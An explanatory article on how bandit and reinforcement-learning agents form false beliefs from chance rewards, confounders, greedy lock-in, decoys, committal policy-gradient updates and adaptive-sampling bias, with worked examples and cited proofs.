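# How reinforcement learners and bandit agents form false beliefs from chance rewards and spurious correlations

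## What it means for a reward learner to hold a false belief

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. It sees only the reward for the action it took, not the right answer or the rewards that other actions would have earned. The agent can therefore mistakenly credit an action with a success that had another cause.

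The simplest setting for such mistakes is the multi-armed bandit, a learning problem named after a gambler facing several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look alike but pay out differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) gives the basic version, in which an algorithm has K options, or arms, and T rounds. In each round it picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. Each arm's rewards come from a fixed distribution that the algorithm does not know. If the reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the arm's probability of success fully describes this distribution.

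Suppose a software agent has to export a company's data every night. It can call either of two tools, A and B, which do the same job at the same cost and sometimes fail. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, built 256 simulated tasks of this type, with success rates of 80–93% for the better tool and 50–70% for the worse one. In this example, tool A succeeds in 90% of runs and tool B in 60%, but the agent does not know these rates and has to estimate them.

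### From rewards to choices

For each tool the agent keeps a value estimate, its current figure for the average reward that the tool will bring. After each run it updates the estimate for the tool it used:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The update moves the old estimate Q a fraction α of the way toward the new reward r. If Q for tool B is 0.5 and α is 0.1, a success moves the estimate to 0.55 and a failure moves it to 0.45. The estimate for tool A stays the same because the run gave no information about tool A.

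The fraction α, or step size, determines how much a single run counts. If the agent uses α = 1/n on its nth run with a tool, Q is the average of all rewards from that tool, and each new run moves it less. With a constant α, recent runs weigh more than old ones, so the estimate can track changes in the tool's reliability but keeps fluctuating. With α = 0.1, one failure lowers an estimate of 0.9 to 0.81, even after hundreds of earlier runs.

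To choose a tool based on its estimates, the agent needs a policy, which is a rule, often a set of probabilities, for choosing actions in each situation. A greedy policy always takes the tool with the highest current estimate. Another policy might do the same in 95% of runs and pick a tool at random in the rest. Those random picks are exploration, which means choosing an action to learn about it rather than because it looks best now. Slivkins points out that an algorithm that always chooses the first arm has no way to discover that the second is better. However, exploration also means using the worse tool in some runs.

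Regret puts a figure on that price. It is the reward lost, up to a given time, compared with always choosing the best option:

R(T) = μ\*·T − Σ μ(aₜ)

Here μ\* is the mean reward of the best arm, μ(aₜ) is the mean reward of the arm the agent chose in round t, and the sum runs over all T rounds. Every run with tool B adds 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 to the regret, so a hundred such runs produce 30 fewer successful exports on average than a hundred runs with tool A. The formula uses true means rather than the outcomes of individual runs, so a run with tool B adds 0.3 even if it succeeds, and a run with tool A adds nothing even if it fails. The agent cannot calculate its own regret because it would need the success rates it is trying to learn.

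### Defining false belief by intervention

For agents like this one, a false belief is a value estimate, policy preference or stored sentence which implies that an action or cue has an effect on reward that it does not have when tested by intervention. Intervening means setting the action from outside, for example by tossing a coin for each export job. Only observing which action came with which reward can give a different answer.

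Suppose that half of the files are small and half are large. Tool A successfully exports 98% of small files and 82% of large ones, while tool B exports 95% and 25%, so their overall success rates are still 90% and 60%. The agent learns from the log of a human operator who could see the file sizes and sent most small files to tool B. Nine in ten of B's files were small and nine in ten of A's were large, but the log doesn't record the sizes. It shows a success rate of 88% for tool B and about 84% for tool A, so B looks better even though A does better on both small and large files.

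da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, express the difference as two averages over a hidden factor u, which in this case is file size. Leaving out the agent's situation, which is the same in every run here, they are:

Action seen: E[R | a] = Σ E[R | a, u] · P(u | a)

Action imposed: E[R | do(a)] = Σ E[R | a, u] · P(u)

E[R | …] is the average reward under the stated conditions, and do(a) means that someone set the action to a. The two averages for tool B differ only in their weights: small files have a weight of 0.9 in the log and 0.5 under intervention. An estimate of 0.88 for tool B therefore summarizes the log accurately but is a false belief about the tool.

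A false belief in this sense can be reasonable. In half of Nakayashiki's simulated tasks, the record included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, so switching to the worse tool after a single failure is a clear error. That statement was missing in the other half, where a reader could fairly take a recent failure as a sign of a current fault.

The 0.88 is a belief stored as a number, but a policy can contain the same error without storing such a number. Policy-gradient methods raise the probability of sampled actions in proportion to how well they scored, and some store only preferences, which are not estimates of reward. If early luck has led such an agent to call tool B in 80% of its runs, the error is in that probability. Agents built on language models can also store the error as text. Some use written memory, in which a model writes a lesson after a run and the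 agent reads it before later runs, while the model's weights stay the same. "Tool A is unreliable, start with tool B" would be a false belief if the lesson came from one chance failure.

An agent can be wrong in one of these places and right in another. If its estimates are 0.7 for tool A and 0.6 for tool B, it underrates tool A but still picks the correct tool. In Nakayashiki's experiment, the model that read a lesson also had a log covering at least 180 runs of each tool, so its input could include both a misleading sentence and the figures that contradicted it.

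### Whether a policy can believe anything

Whether a table of numbers or a set of probabilities can believe anything depends on what belief requires, and philosophers disagree about that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most philosophers of mind accept some version of representationalism, which holds that a believer typically has an inner representation with the content of the belief, and that this representation plays the right role in its thinking. Dispositionalists look instead at actual and potential behaviour, and hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act as though it is true. An agent that always calls tool B before any other tool comes much closer to belief on the dispositionalist view than on the representationalist one.

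A well-known difficulty for the dispositional view is that behaviour depends on desires as well as beliefs. Someone who expects rain but likes getting wet will leave the umbrella at home. This is less of a problem with a reward learner if we know what it is trying to achieve. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a method for using an agent's policy and goal to recover an approximate model of how the environment responds to actions. The recovered model is more accurate when the agent performs better or can achieve more complex goals. A bandit agent choosing between two tools is much simpler, and its policy may reveal only which tool it ranks higher.

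Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes "generalized" attitudes, a broader category that avoids the dispute about minds because it does not require one. A thermostat may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal. A reward learner can have a "false belief" in this same broad sense. The term describes what the learner's behaviour or text implies about the effect of an action, and an intervention can show whether that is correct. The word "belief" may still mislead, since it suggests a single coherent opinion where there may be several conflicting records.

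### Five sources of non-reproducible success

False beliefs often begin with a non-reproducible success, which is one that would not recur at the same rate if the agent repeated the action in a situation that looked the same to it. Such successes have five sources.

The simplest source of false belief is chance. Tool B fails 40% of the time, but it has about a 22% chance (0.6³) of succeeding in all of its first three runs and looking perfect.

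The reward may also be nonstationary, meaning that its distribution changes over time. If tool B relies on a server that was idle the week the agent first tried it, the tool's success rate will fall once the server gets busy.

A hidden cause, or confounder, is a third factor that influences both what the agent does or sees and the reward it gets. File size was the confounder in the operator's log, and tool B would no longer score 88% if the agent sent it files of every size.

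Some correlations come from the agent's own habits, an effect that Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. For example, an agent might read each job sheet and sort the jobs into two folders, one for jobs that suit tool A and one for jobs that suit tool B. In time, it learns to choose the tool from the folder alone. The folder is no longer a reliable guide if somebody else sorts the jobs.

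Finally, the score itself can be faulty. If the program that checks each export accepts any non-empty file, tool B can earn full reward for files with half the rows missing. Using tool B again may well earn the same reward, but it would not produce a correct export.

In each of these cases the agent has the same evidence, a run with tool B and a reward of 1, so telling them apart takes further tests, which differ by case. Repeating the run many times shows whether the reward was due to chance, and repeating it some weeks later can show whether the world has changed. Choosing between the tools by coin toss keeps file size from influencing the choice. None of these tests helps with a faulty score, which has to be caught by checking the exported files separately.

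### Errors that more data corrects, and errors that keep the data away

An unlucky start does little lasting harm to an agent that keeps running both tools. Slivkins shows that after n runs of an arm, its average reward lies within √(2 log T / n) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − 2/T⁴. Quadrupling the number of runs halves that margin. Eventually the margins around the two averages become smaller than the gap between the tools, and the agent can tell which is better.

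Other errors keep the learner from gathering the data that would correct them. If tool A fails on its first run and tool B succeeds, a greedy agent will never call tool A again. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) recounts this classic example. When a learner keeps choosing an inferior option in this way, researchers call it lock-in. The agent's estimate for tool B becomes more and more accurate, while its estimate for tool A stays at zero.

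More data therefore won't necessarily correct an error. A longer log from the same operator would only give a more precise estimate of the misleading 88%. Habits can persist for a similar reason. *Breaking Habits* (2025) describes them as shortcuts that work only along the paths an agent typically follows, so an agent that stays on those paths never sees them fail. Repeating a behaviour can also make it appear to work. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* recounts B. F. Skinner's explanation along these lines for why pigeons fed at fixed times repeated whatever they had been doing when food arrived.

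### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof establishes what follows from its assumptions in every case they cover, but not how often deployed systems meet those assumptions. For instance, Slivkins and colleagues prove that in a broad class of bandit problems, the greedy algorithm, if it starts with one sample of each arm, has a positive probability of staying on an inferior arm forever. They add that this probability could be quite low.

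Controlled experiments vary one factor and hold the others fixed, so that a difference in behaviour can be traced to that factor. Nakayashiki assigned a success or a failure to each scripted run and had a model write a lesson from it. The experiment then compared readers that had the same log and the same report of the previous run but different memory items. This design, with 90,084 answers from 11 language models, can show that a lesson changed a choice, but not how often real agents face such a choice. The models also named a tool but did not run it.

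Observing running systems is better suited to finding out how often false beliefs form, because it captures the tasks and errors that actually occur. It has the same weakness as the operator's log, since a hidden cause may lie behind any pattern when nobody set the actions from outside. Running the same system again with the tasks in a different order is closer to an experiment. Nakayashiki cites 2026 work by Ye and colleagues that did this with two self-improving methods and found large differences between runs, as well as spurious memories caused by evaluator errors. Differences that large show that a single run is weak evidence about a method, but they do not identify which lucky or unlucky event led to which belief.

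## Proofs that a learner can settle on the wrong option for good

In a small enough bandit, we can calculate by hand which chance rewards mislead a learner and how often they occur. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, arm B gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, and both give 0 otherwise. The greedy algorithm tries each arm once, then always chooses the arm with the higher average reward.

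With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, A gives a reward of 0 on its first try and B gives 1. A's average is then 0. B's average after n tries is at least 1/n because its first try gave 1, so it always stays above zero. The algorithm therefore never chooses A again and loses an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 in every further round. Averaged over many learners, the loss is at least 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 per round.

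The true figure is higher because other starts can end the same way. If both arms give 0 on their first try, the algorithm picks between them at random until one gives a reward, then stays with that arm for good. B is the first to give a reward in 5 out of 12 such cases, which raises the probability of lock-in to about 0.21 and the average loss to about 0.04 per round. Even if both first tries succeed, the learner can end up on B if A then has a bad run.

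These averages combine two very different outcomes. A greedy learner eventually settles on one arm permanently, because if it kept switching between the two, their average rewards would approach 0.7 and 0.5 and it would stop choosing B. Most learners settle on A and lose nothing more, while the rest settle on B and lose 0.2 in every round.

### Sellers who stop experimenting

Economists studied a similar problem in the 1970s. As *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* recounts, a monopolist who does not know how demand depends on price often faces something like a two-armed bandit. Each price is an arm, and sales at one price may reveal little about sales at another. Rothschild (1974) gave the classic treatment in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*. Even a seller who follows the best possible policy is generally not certain to eventually learn the truth about demand when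 choosing from a finite set of prices.

Unlike a greedy learner, this seller plans ahead and experiments when the information is worth more than the profit it gives up. But it values later profits less than earlier ones, so after enough bad luck with the better price, another trial may no longer seem worth the lost profit. The seller then stops trying that price, even though it could still be wrong about it. Lock-in can therefore be part of an optimal policy for an impatient learner.

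### Decoys

In the example with arms A and B, rewards from B carry no information about A. In many other problems, one arm's rewards do carry information about another. For instance, if the learner knew that the two success rates add up to 1.2, it could estimate A's rate from B's rewards. Slivkins and colleagues work out when such knowledge protects a greedy learner. Their learner starts with a finite list of possible reward functions, one of which is the true one. Each function gives a mean reward for every arm. After each round, the greedy algorithm finds the function that best fits all rewards so far (by least squares) and picks the arm with the highest mean reward under that function.

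Whether this works depends on whether the list contains a decoy. A decoy is a false reward function that gives the correct mean for some inferior arm and also ranks that arm as the best. In symbols, if f\* is the true function with best arm a\*, then f_dec is a decoy with best arm a_dec if

f_dec(a_dec) = f\*(a_dec) < f\*(a\*)

The true means of A and B are 0.7 and 0.5. If the list also includes the pair 0.3 and 0.5, that pair is a decoy. It gives the correct mean for B but understates the mean for A, so a learner that only plays B will never see a reward that counts against it.

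A problem is self-identifiable if knowing the true mean reward of any inferior arm, along with the list of possible reward functions, is enough to show that the arm is inferior. For example, if the list only contains pairs that add up to 1.2, learning that B's mean reward is 0.5 reveals that A's is 0.7, so B is inferior. This is true exactly when the problem's true reward function has no decoy.

The main theorem has two halves. For a self-identifiable problem with K arms, the expected regret of the greedy algorithm after t rounds is at most

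T₀ + (K/Γ)² · O(log t)

Here T₀ is the number of rounds of starting data, and Γ is the smallest nonzero difference, on any arm, between the true function and another function on the list. O(log t) means "at most a constant times log t", and regret that grows this slowly becomes negligible per round. Regret grows slowly because once an inferior arm has been played often enough, only functions with the correct mean for that arm still fit the data. All of them rank the arm as inferior, so the algorithm drops it.

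The other half covers problems with a decoy. If the algorithm starts with one sample of each arm, it has a positive probability, p_dec, of playing the decoy arm in every later round. Its expected regret therefore grows in proportion to time, at a rate of at least p_dec times the gap between the best arm and the decoy arm.

The proof of this half combines two events. In the first, the starting samples of all the other arms fall close to the values that the decoy gives them. For A and B, this means that the single reward from A is closer to 0.3 than to 0.7. (The theorem assumes normally distributed noise, so a single reward can take such a value.) In the second, the running average of the decoy arm stays close to its true mean forever, which requires no bad luck with that arm. If both happen, the decoy always fits the data best. The events are independent because they concern different arms,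 and each has a positive probability.

The theorem's lower bound on p_dec is e^(−O(K/Γ²)), where Γ is now measured from the decoy. If the list contains only the two pairs above, K/Γ² is 2/0.4² = 12.5. The theorem doesn't specify the constant in the exponent, but if it is 1, the bound is e^(−12.5), or about 4 in a million.

Slivkins and colleagues then look for decoys in several widely studied classes of bandits, using versions with finitely many possible values. Almost all problems in the following classes have one:

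- **Linear bandits,** in which the reward is a weighted sum of an arm's features.
- **Lipschitz bandits,** in which similar arms must have similar rewards.
- **Polynomial bandits,** including quadratic ones, in which each arm is a number and the reward is a polynomial function of it.

A decoy can arise even in a small linear problem. Suppose each arm is a pair of settings, each +1 or −1, and the true weights are 0.6 and 0.2. The best arm, (+1, +1), earns 0.8, while (+1, −1) earns 0.4. If the weights were 0.3 and −0.1, (+1, −1) would still earn 0.4 but would be the best arm. A learner that plays only (+1, −1) cannot tell which set of weights is true.

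The greedy algorithm succeeds on self-identifiable problems, but so does any algorithm that stops playing arms once the data show that they are inferior. Greedy learning is thus guaranteed to work only where deliberate exploration is unnecessary.

### How much starting data helps

More starting data makes lock-in rarer, but not as quickly as the first example suggests. With ten starting samples of each arm instead of one, the probability that A fails every time is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023), in *Bandit Social Learning*, show that this badly understates the risk. They consider two arms whose mean rewards differ by Δ and are not too close to 0 or 1. If the greedy algorithm starts with N₀ samples of each, the probability that it never chooses the better arm afterwards is at least of the order of

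(1/√N₀) · e^(−O(N₀Δ²))

If Δ is small compared with 1/√N₀, the exponential factor hardly matters, and four times as much starting data only halves the bound. If the gap is large, the exponential factor dominates and extra starting data lowers the bound much more. Lock-in can occur even if A sometimes succeeds, as long as its starting average is low enough that B's average never falls below it.

Banihashem and colleagues based their model on online reviews. Each customer reads all earlier reviews, buys one of two products, and leaves a review. Customers have no reason to try the product that looks worse just to inform later customers, so the whole population can behave like one greedy learner and keep buying the inferior product.

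### Where greedy learning does well

Greedy learning avoids the drawbacks of exploration. Slivkins and colleagues point out that exploration can be wasteful or risky for the current user, while most of the benefit goes to later users. It also makes systems more complex. They cite large-scale experiments in which some settings needed exploration and others did not.

Greedy learners can do well if their circumstances vary enough. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees some information (the context) before each choice, such as the size and format of a file it has to export. Different arms look best in different contexts, so the learner gets varied data without deliberately exploring. For linear contextual bandits, Slivkins and colleagues prove that there is no decoy if the contexts for each arm vary independently and in every direction, because the learner then sees enough different contexts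 under any policy to determine all the weights.

Even tiny variations are enough in principle, but less variation means slower learning: the known regret bounds for contexts with random noise of size σ are on the order of √T/σ. Decoys can reappear if the contexts vary in only some directions. They are also the norm when the learner knows only that similar contexts and arms have similar rewards, because data from one situation then reveals little about distant ones.

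Having many good arms also helps. Slivkins and colleagues cite results in which a greedy learner's regret per round shrinks toward zero when the number of arms is much larger than √T (far more than 100 arms for 10,000 rounds) and their mean rewards are spread evenly. Bad luck will rule out many good arms, but the learner only needs to keep one that is nearly as good as the best.

Finally, lock-in costs little if the learner has few rounds left to lose. Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, study arms that pay 0 or 1 over a fixed number of rounds, such as the patients in a clinical trial or the length of a product launch. They split regret into the cost of permanently choosing the wrong arm, which grows with the number of rounds, and the one-off cost of testing arms before dropping them. Their proposal is to keep the greedy rule but calculate each arm's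 score as

(S + α) / (N + β)

where S is the arm's number of successes and N its number of tries. The constants α and β act like imaginary successes and tries, which make the algorithm slower to give up on an arm. With α = β = 5, an A that has failed once scores 5/6, or about 0.83, and a B that has succeeded once scores 1. As B's tries add up, its score falls toward 0.5 and the algorithm goes back to A.

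The approximation in the paper puts the probability of lock-in on B at about 3% with these constants, and at under 0.2% with α = β = 10. The one-off cost of testing doubles from about 1.5 to 3 units of reward. Whether this is worth it depends on the number of rounds. For two arms, the paper's formula implies that plain greedy gives the lowest upper bound on regret up to a threshold of

p₁(1 − p₁) / Δ²

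rounds, where p₁ is the success rate of the better arm. This works out at only about 5 rounds for A and B, but at 624 rounds for two arms with success rates of 0.52 and 0.50. It is a rough guide because it comes from a bound that assumes strong regularization. Still, it suggests that plain greedy learning is a reasonable choice mainly when the options are so similar that a mistake hardly matters, or when there is almost no time to benefit from exploring.

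### What it costs to keep exploring

The simplest remedy for lock-in is an ε-greedy algorithm, which picks a random arm in a fixed share of rounds, for example 10%. It keeps sampling both arms, so their averages approach the true values and A's eventually stays higher. But half of the random picks still go to B, which lowers the expected reward by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 per round for as long as the algorithm runs. This loss per round is smaller than the average loss from greedy lock-in, but the total still grows in proportion to time.

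Optimistic algorithms explore less as they learn more. The best known is UCB1 (short for "upper confidence bound"), which adds a bonus to each arm's average and takes the arm with the highest total:

average reward + √(2 log t / n)

Here t is the current round and n is the number of times the algorithm has tried the arm. The bonus of a neglected arm keeps rising, because log t grows while n stays the same, so the algorithm eventually tries A again even after a bad start.

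UCB1 loses some reward because it keeps testing B. Setting the two totals equal gives an estimate of about 130 plays of B in the first 1,000 rounds and about 310 in the first 10,000, which lose 26 and 62 units of reward. The greedy algorithm loses an average of at least 42 and 425 units over the same periods. Thompson sampling, another standard method, randomly draws a plausible success rate for each arm, based on the results so far, and plays the arm with the highest draw. For a given pair of arms, the regret of UCB1 and Thompson sampling grows only with the logarithm of time.

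A modestly optimistic learner can still settle on the worse arm for good. Banihashem and colleagues let each learner score an arm anywhere within √(η/n) of its average reward, where n is the number of times the arm has been tried and η is a constant. This covers optimistic and pessimistic learners, learners that give more weight to recent rewards, and some that choose at random. They prove that the probability of never choosing the better arm is at least e^(−O(η)), provided that there is enough starting data. Because the margin depends only on n, it does not grow while an arm goes untried, so a poor enough start can rule the arm out for good. UCB1 avoids this because its η in effect increases with the logarithm of the total number of rounds.

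Not every customer in the review model has to explore. If a fraction q of them are optimists, their purchases add data that everyone else can use, and the regret of the whole population is at most of the order of T · e^(−Ω(η)) + η/q, where Ω(η) means at least a constant times η. For pessimists of any degree, the proven lower bound on the probability of failure is about the same as for plain greedy learners.

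Zhou and colleagues compared many of these methods in simulations. The table shows the average regret for two arms over 100 pairs of success rates drawn at random between 0.01 and 0.99, with 5,000 runs per pair. The regularized greedy algorithm in the last row sets α and β from its own data and does not need to know the number of rounds in advance.

| Algorithm | Regret after 1,200 rounds | Regret after 3,200 rounds |
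|---|---|---|
| Plain greedy | 42.5 | 112 |
| ε-greedy, 10% random picks | 23.4 | 56.1 |
| UCB1 | 21.4 | 32.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.04 | 7.92 |
| Regularized greedy | 4.16 | 5.54 |

Plain greedy did worst in both cases, and its regret rose almost linearly with the number of rounds, as expected if some runs were stuck on the wrong arm. The "greedy advantage" in the title therefore refers to the regularized version. That version can still lock in on a wrong arm. It does well because this happens so rarely that the added regret is negligible over a few thousand rounds, and because it loses less reward to exploration than its rivals.

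### Policies that reinforce their own choices

Policy-gradient methods can lock in without comparing averages at all. They store a preference θ for each action and turn the preferences into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

π(a) = e^θ(a) / Σ e^θ(b)

The sum runs over all actions b. Suppose the agent chooses action a and receives reward R. In the plain version of the method, which researchers call the stochastic gradient bandit, it then makes these updates:

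θ(a) ← θ(a) + η(1 − π(a))R

θ(b) ← θ(b) − ηπ(b)R, for every other action b

Here η is the learning rate, which determines the size of each update. Another version, natural policy gradient, adds ηR/π(a) to the preference for the chosen action and leaves the others unchanged. It learns much faster if the agent can calculate the exact average effect of a change in its policy. In practice, agents have to estimate this effect from the actions they happen to take.

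If all rewards are positive, both versions increase the probability of whatever action the agent has just taken, even an inferior one. The agent is then more likely to repeat the action, and each repeat increases its probability again. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) calls this committal behaviour and shows that it depends on a detail that many researchers had treated as harmless.

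The baseline is a number b that the agent subtracts from each reward R before the update. Subtracting it does not change the average direction of the updates, so researchers mainly used it to make them less noisy. But it does change the update after each individual choice. With a low baseline, R − b is positive even for poor actions, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it tries. With a high baseline, R − b is usually negative, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat its latest choice and keeps trying others.

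Chung and colleagues tested natural policy gradient on two arms, one that always gave a reward of 1 and one that always gave 0. With a baseline of −1, even a reward of 0 counted as +1. They ran the algorithm 100 times for 200 steps at each of three learning rates. It settled on the zero-reward arm in 5%, 14% and 22% of runs, from the lowest learning rate to the highest.

They also derive a lower bound on the probability that such an agent never picks the better arm. For example, if the agent starts with a 27% probability of choosing the better arm and has a learning rate of 1 and the same baseline, the probability that it never chooses that arm is at least 55%.

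To show that noise in the updates was not the explanation, they used three arms that paid 1, 0.7 and 0. They calculated the baseline that makes the updates least noisy, then raised or lowered it by 0.5. Either change increases the noise by the same amount. All 15 runs with the higher baseline reached the best arm, while some runs with the lower baseline and some with the original one settled on the second best.

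A baseline between the best and second-best rewards would always push the agent toward the best arm, but choosing one requires knowing those rewards. The current policy's expected reward is a more practical baseline, and all the runs that used it also reached the best arm, although some were slow.

The same pattern appeared in a task with many steps, a 10 × 10 grid with four rooms and goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Agents with lower baselines settled on a fixed routine sooner and tended to collect less reward. With the lowest baseline, the agent got stuck on a routine that reached no goal.

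Forced exploration works here as well. Chung and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient reaches the best arm with any bounded baseline if a separate policy collects the data and keeps trying every action. The smallest probability that this policy gives to any action may shrink over time, but it must shrink more slowly than 1/√t. The agent must also correct its updates for the fact that another policy chose the actions.

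### How fast is too fast

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turn committal behaviour into a quantity. Imagine that the agent draws the same action a in every round, and measure how quickly its policy shuts out everything else. The committal rate κ is the largest power α for which the remaining probability, 1 − π(a), shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α:

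κ = sup { α ≥ 0 : limsup t^α · (1 − π_t(a)) < ∞ }

The committal rate is 0 if the policy's probability of choosing an action never approaches 1, and infinite if the probability of choosing any other action shrinks exponentially. The main theorem is that a method is guaranteed to reach the best action only if its committal rate is at most 1 for every inferior action it could choose at the start.

If the agent's chance of trying something else at step t falls like 1/t, these chances add up to infinity, and the agent will eventually try something else. If the chance falls much faster, the sum is finite, and there is a positive probability that the agent never does.

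Suppose actions A and B always give rewards of 0.7 and 0.5, with no randomness. An agent starts with equal preferences and a learning rate of 1. If it draws B first, natural policy gradient raises B's probability to 73%, and further draws of B raise it to 84%, 91%, 94% and so on. The product of this whole sequence, including the first 50%, is about 0.24, so roughly one agent in four will choose B forever without trying A. After 100 draws of B in a row, the probability of A is below 1 in 10²².

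The plain method's update contains the factor 1 − π(a), so each step gets smaller as the policy becomes more certain. After 100 draws of B in a row, A still has a probability of about 1%, and in the long run this probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/t. Mei and colleagues show that the plain method's committal rate is exactly 1, while that of natural policy gradient is infinite. They also prove that natural policy gradient has a positive probability of settling on any available action.

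This adds a type of chance event that the greedy example did not contain, the order in which the agent happens to draw its first actions. That order can determine what the agent does forever. Measuring rewards more precisely would not help, because the rewards are fixed and the agent already sees them correctly.

A low committal rate does not guarantee success. An agent that never updates its policy has a rate of 0 and learns nothing, and one with a very high baseline can keep switching between actions indefinitely. Mei and colleagues also prove that a method cannot both be certain to reach the best action and approach its final policy faster than 1/t, unless it has outside information that separates good actions from bad ones. The proof covers methods that learn from their own choices and do not lower the probability of the best action when they draw it.

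Mei and colleagues suggest that this explains why results in reinforcement learning often depend on the random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws. Popular algorithms such as PPO build on natural policy gradient and would share its risk. The explanation is plausible, but the proofs use fixed rewards and much simpler updates than PPO's. Mei and colleagues also suggest running the algorithm several times and keeping the best result. If each run independently has a one-in-four chance of failing, the chance that five runs all fail is about one in a thousand.

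### What an eventual guarantee leaves open

*Small steps no more* (2025) gives a stronger guarantee for the plain method, proving that the stochastic gradient bandit reaches the best arm with probability 1 at any constant learning rate, even if the rewards are noisy. The proof assumes that rewards stay within a fixed range and that no two arms have the same mean reward. Earlier proofs for constant learning rates required the rate to be very small.

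The proof first shows that the agent cannot end up drawing a single action forever. If it did, the preferences for all other actions would stay bounded, and so would the preference for that action, because its updates shrink as the policy becomes more certain. Every action's probability would then stay above some minimum, so the agent would have to draw the others again. The agent must therefore keep drawing at least two actions forever. The rest of the proof shows that the best action is one of them and that it eventually gains on all the others.

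However, "eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose the rewards are still fixed at 0.7 and 0.5, but the learning rate is 100. If the agent draws B first, that single update reduces the probability of A to about 2 in 10²², so the agent is almost certain to choose the worse option. Even if this probability fell no further, an agent making a billion choices per second would need more than 100,000 years on average to try A. The theorem still holds, because the agent will try A at some point, and that one draw will be enough to reverse its preference.

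*Small steps no more* reports a milder version of this in simulations with four arms, whose mean rewards were 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. The algorithm ran ten times for a million steps at each learning rate. At rates of 1 and 10, every run quickly approached the best arm. One run in ten at a rate of 100, and three in ten at 1,000, were still far from it at the end. Most of the other runs at these high rates came closer to the best arm than those at lower rates. One run at a rate of 100 recovered after a long period with almost no progress, so a policy that has stopped improving may be close to the best arm or stuck on another one.

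## Proofs that self-chosen samples bias value estimates

A learner that keeps trying every option avoids lock-in, but its value estimates can still be wrong on average. Most learners collect more data on options that have done well so far, which is enough to distort an average even if the learner records every reward and computes the average correctly.

An estimate is biased if its average over many repetitions of the same experiment differs from the true value. If an agent decides in advance to run a tool 20 times, the average of the 20 rewards is unbiased. It may be too high or too low in any one experiment, but these errors cancel out over many. The average can be biased if early results influence how many runs follow.

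### The hot stove effect

*Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) describes a "hot stove effect" that arises when learners repeat what has worked. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, not even a cold one. A learner tries an option again if it looks better than it is, and the new results lower the estimate, but it avoids an option that looks worse than it is, so that estimate stays too low.

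To explain why people and organizations seem to dislike risk and change, Denrell and March showed that learners can end up avoiding risky and new options without any such dislike. A risky option has more variable results, so it is more likely to start badly enough for the learner to drop it. Slower or less precise learning weakens the bias, but it also makes the learner stay longer with options that really are bad.

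*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) shows that a learner's estimate of an option's value can be biased even if the learner only samples the option less after poor results and never drops it. Suppose an option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner takes two samples. If their average is positive, it takes ten more, and otherwise it takes only one more. Its final estimate is the average of all its samples.

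Half of all learners start with a positive average, typically around 0.564. They take ten more samples, which have an expected average of 0, so their expected final estimate is 0.564 × 2/12 = 0.094. The other half start at about −0.564 and take only one more sample, so their expected final estimate is −0.564 × 2/3 = −0.376. Over all learners, the expected estimate is (0.094 − 0.376)/2 = −0.141, although the true mean is 0.

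Most individual learners also end up with estimates that are too low. Of those with a bad start, about 80% are still below zero after their one extra sample. Of those with a good start, about 37% fall below zero after their ten. Overall, 58.5% of learners end up below zero, close to the 58.7% in Denrell's simulation.

For k first samples, followed by h more if their average is above a threshold c and l more if it is not, Denrell's formula for the expected estimate is

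E[x̄₂] = −σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π)(k + l)(k + h)) · e^(−c²k/2σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs, and the true mean is still 0. With c = 0, the bias is proportional to σ, so it goes from −0.141 at σ = 1 to −0.705 at σ = 5. This is one reason the hot stove effect biases learners against risky options.

The bias does not depend on the normal distribution. If u is the true mean, x̄₁ the first average and n the number of later samples, the expected final estimate is

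E[x̄₂] = u + Cov(x̄₁, k/(k + n))

The fraction k/(k + n) is the weight of the first samples in the final average. If good results lead to more sampling, this weight tends to be small when the first average is high, so the covariance is negative. The covariance is positive if bad results lead to more sampling. A developer who reruns a tool mainly after it has failed will therefore tend to overrate it.

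Denrell proves that estimates updated with a constant step size have the same bias if they start at the true mean. For plain averages, the bias disappears as the number of samples grows, so it matters most for agents that judge an option from a few trials.

### Bayesian learners

The plain average treats a result from 3 samples like a result from 12, which might seem to cause the bias. A Bayesian learner accounts for the difference. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution for how good such options are, and moves away from it only slightly if it has little data.

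Denrell proves that when Bayesian learners have the right prior, their average belief across many learners with different options equals the average true value, whatever rule decides the sample size. This is because a rational belief already includes everything the learner can expect to find out. New data may move the belief up or down, but the expected change is zero.

Even so, most of these learners end up with a negative belief about their option. Denrell simulated the same sampling rule for options whose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Only half of the options had true values below zero, but 53.4% of the beliefs were below zero when the payoff variance was also 1, and 57.7% when it was 5. Learners with negative beliefs have fewer samples, so their beliefs stay closer to zero. Fewer learners have positive beliefs, but those beliefs are further from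 zero, so the two groups balance out in the average.

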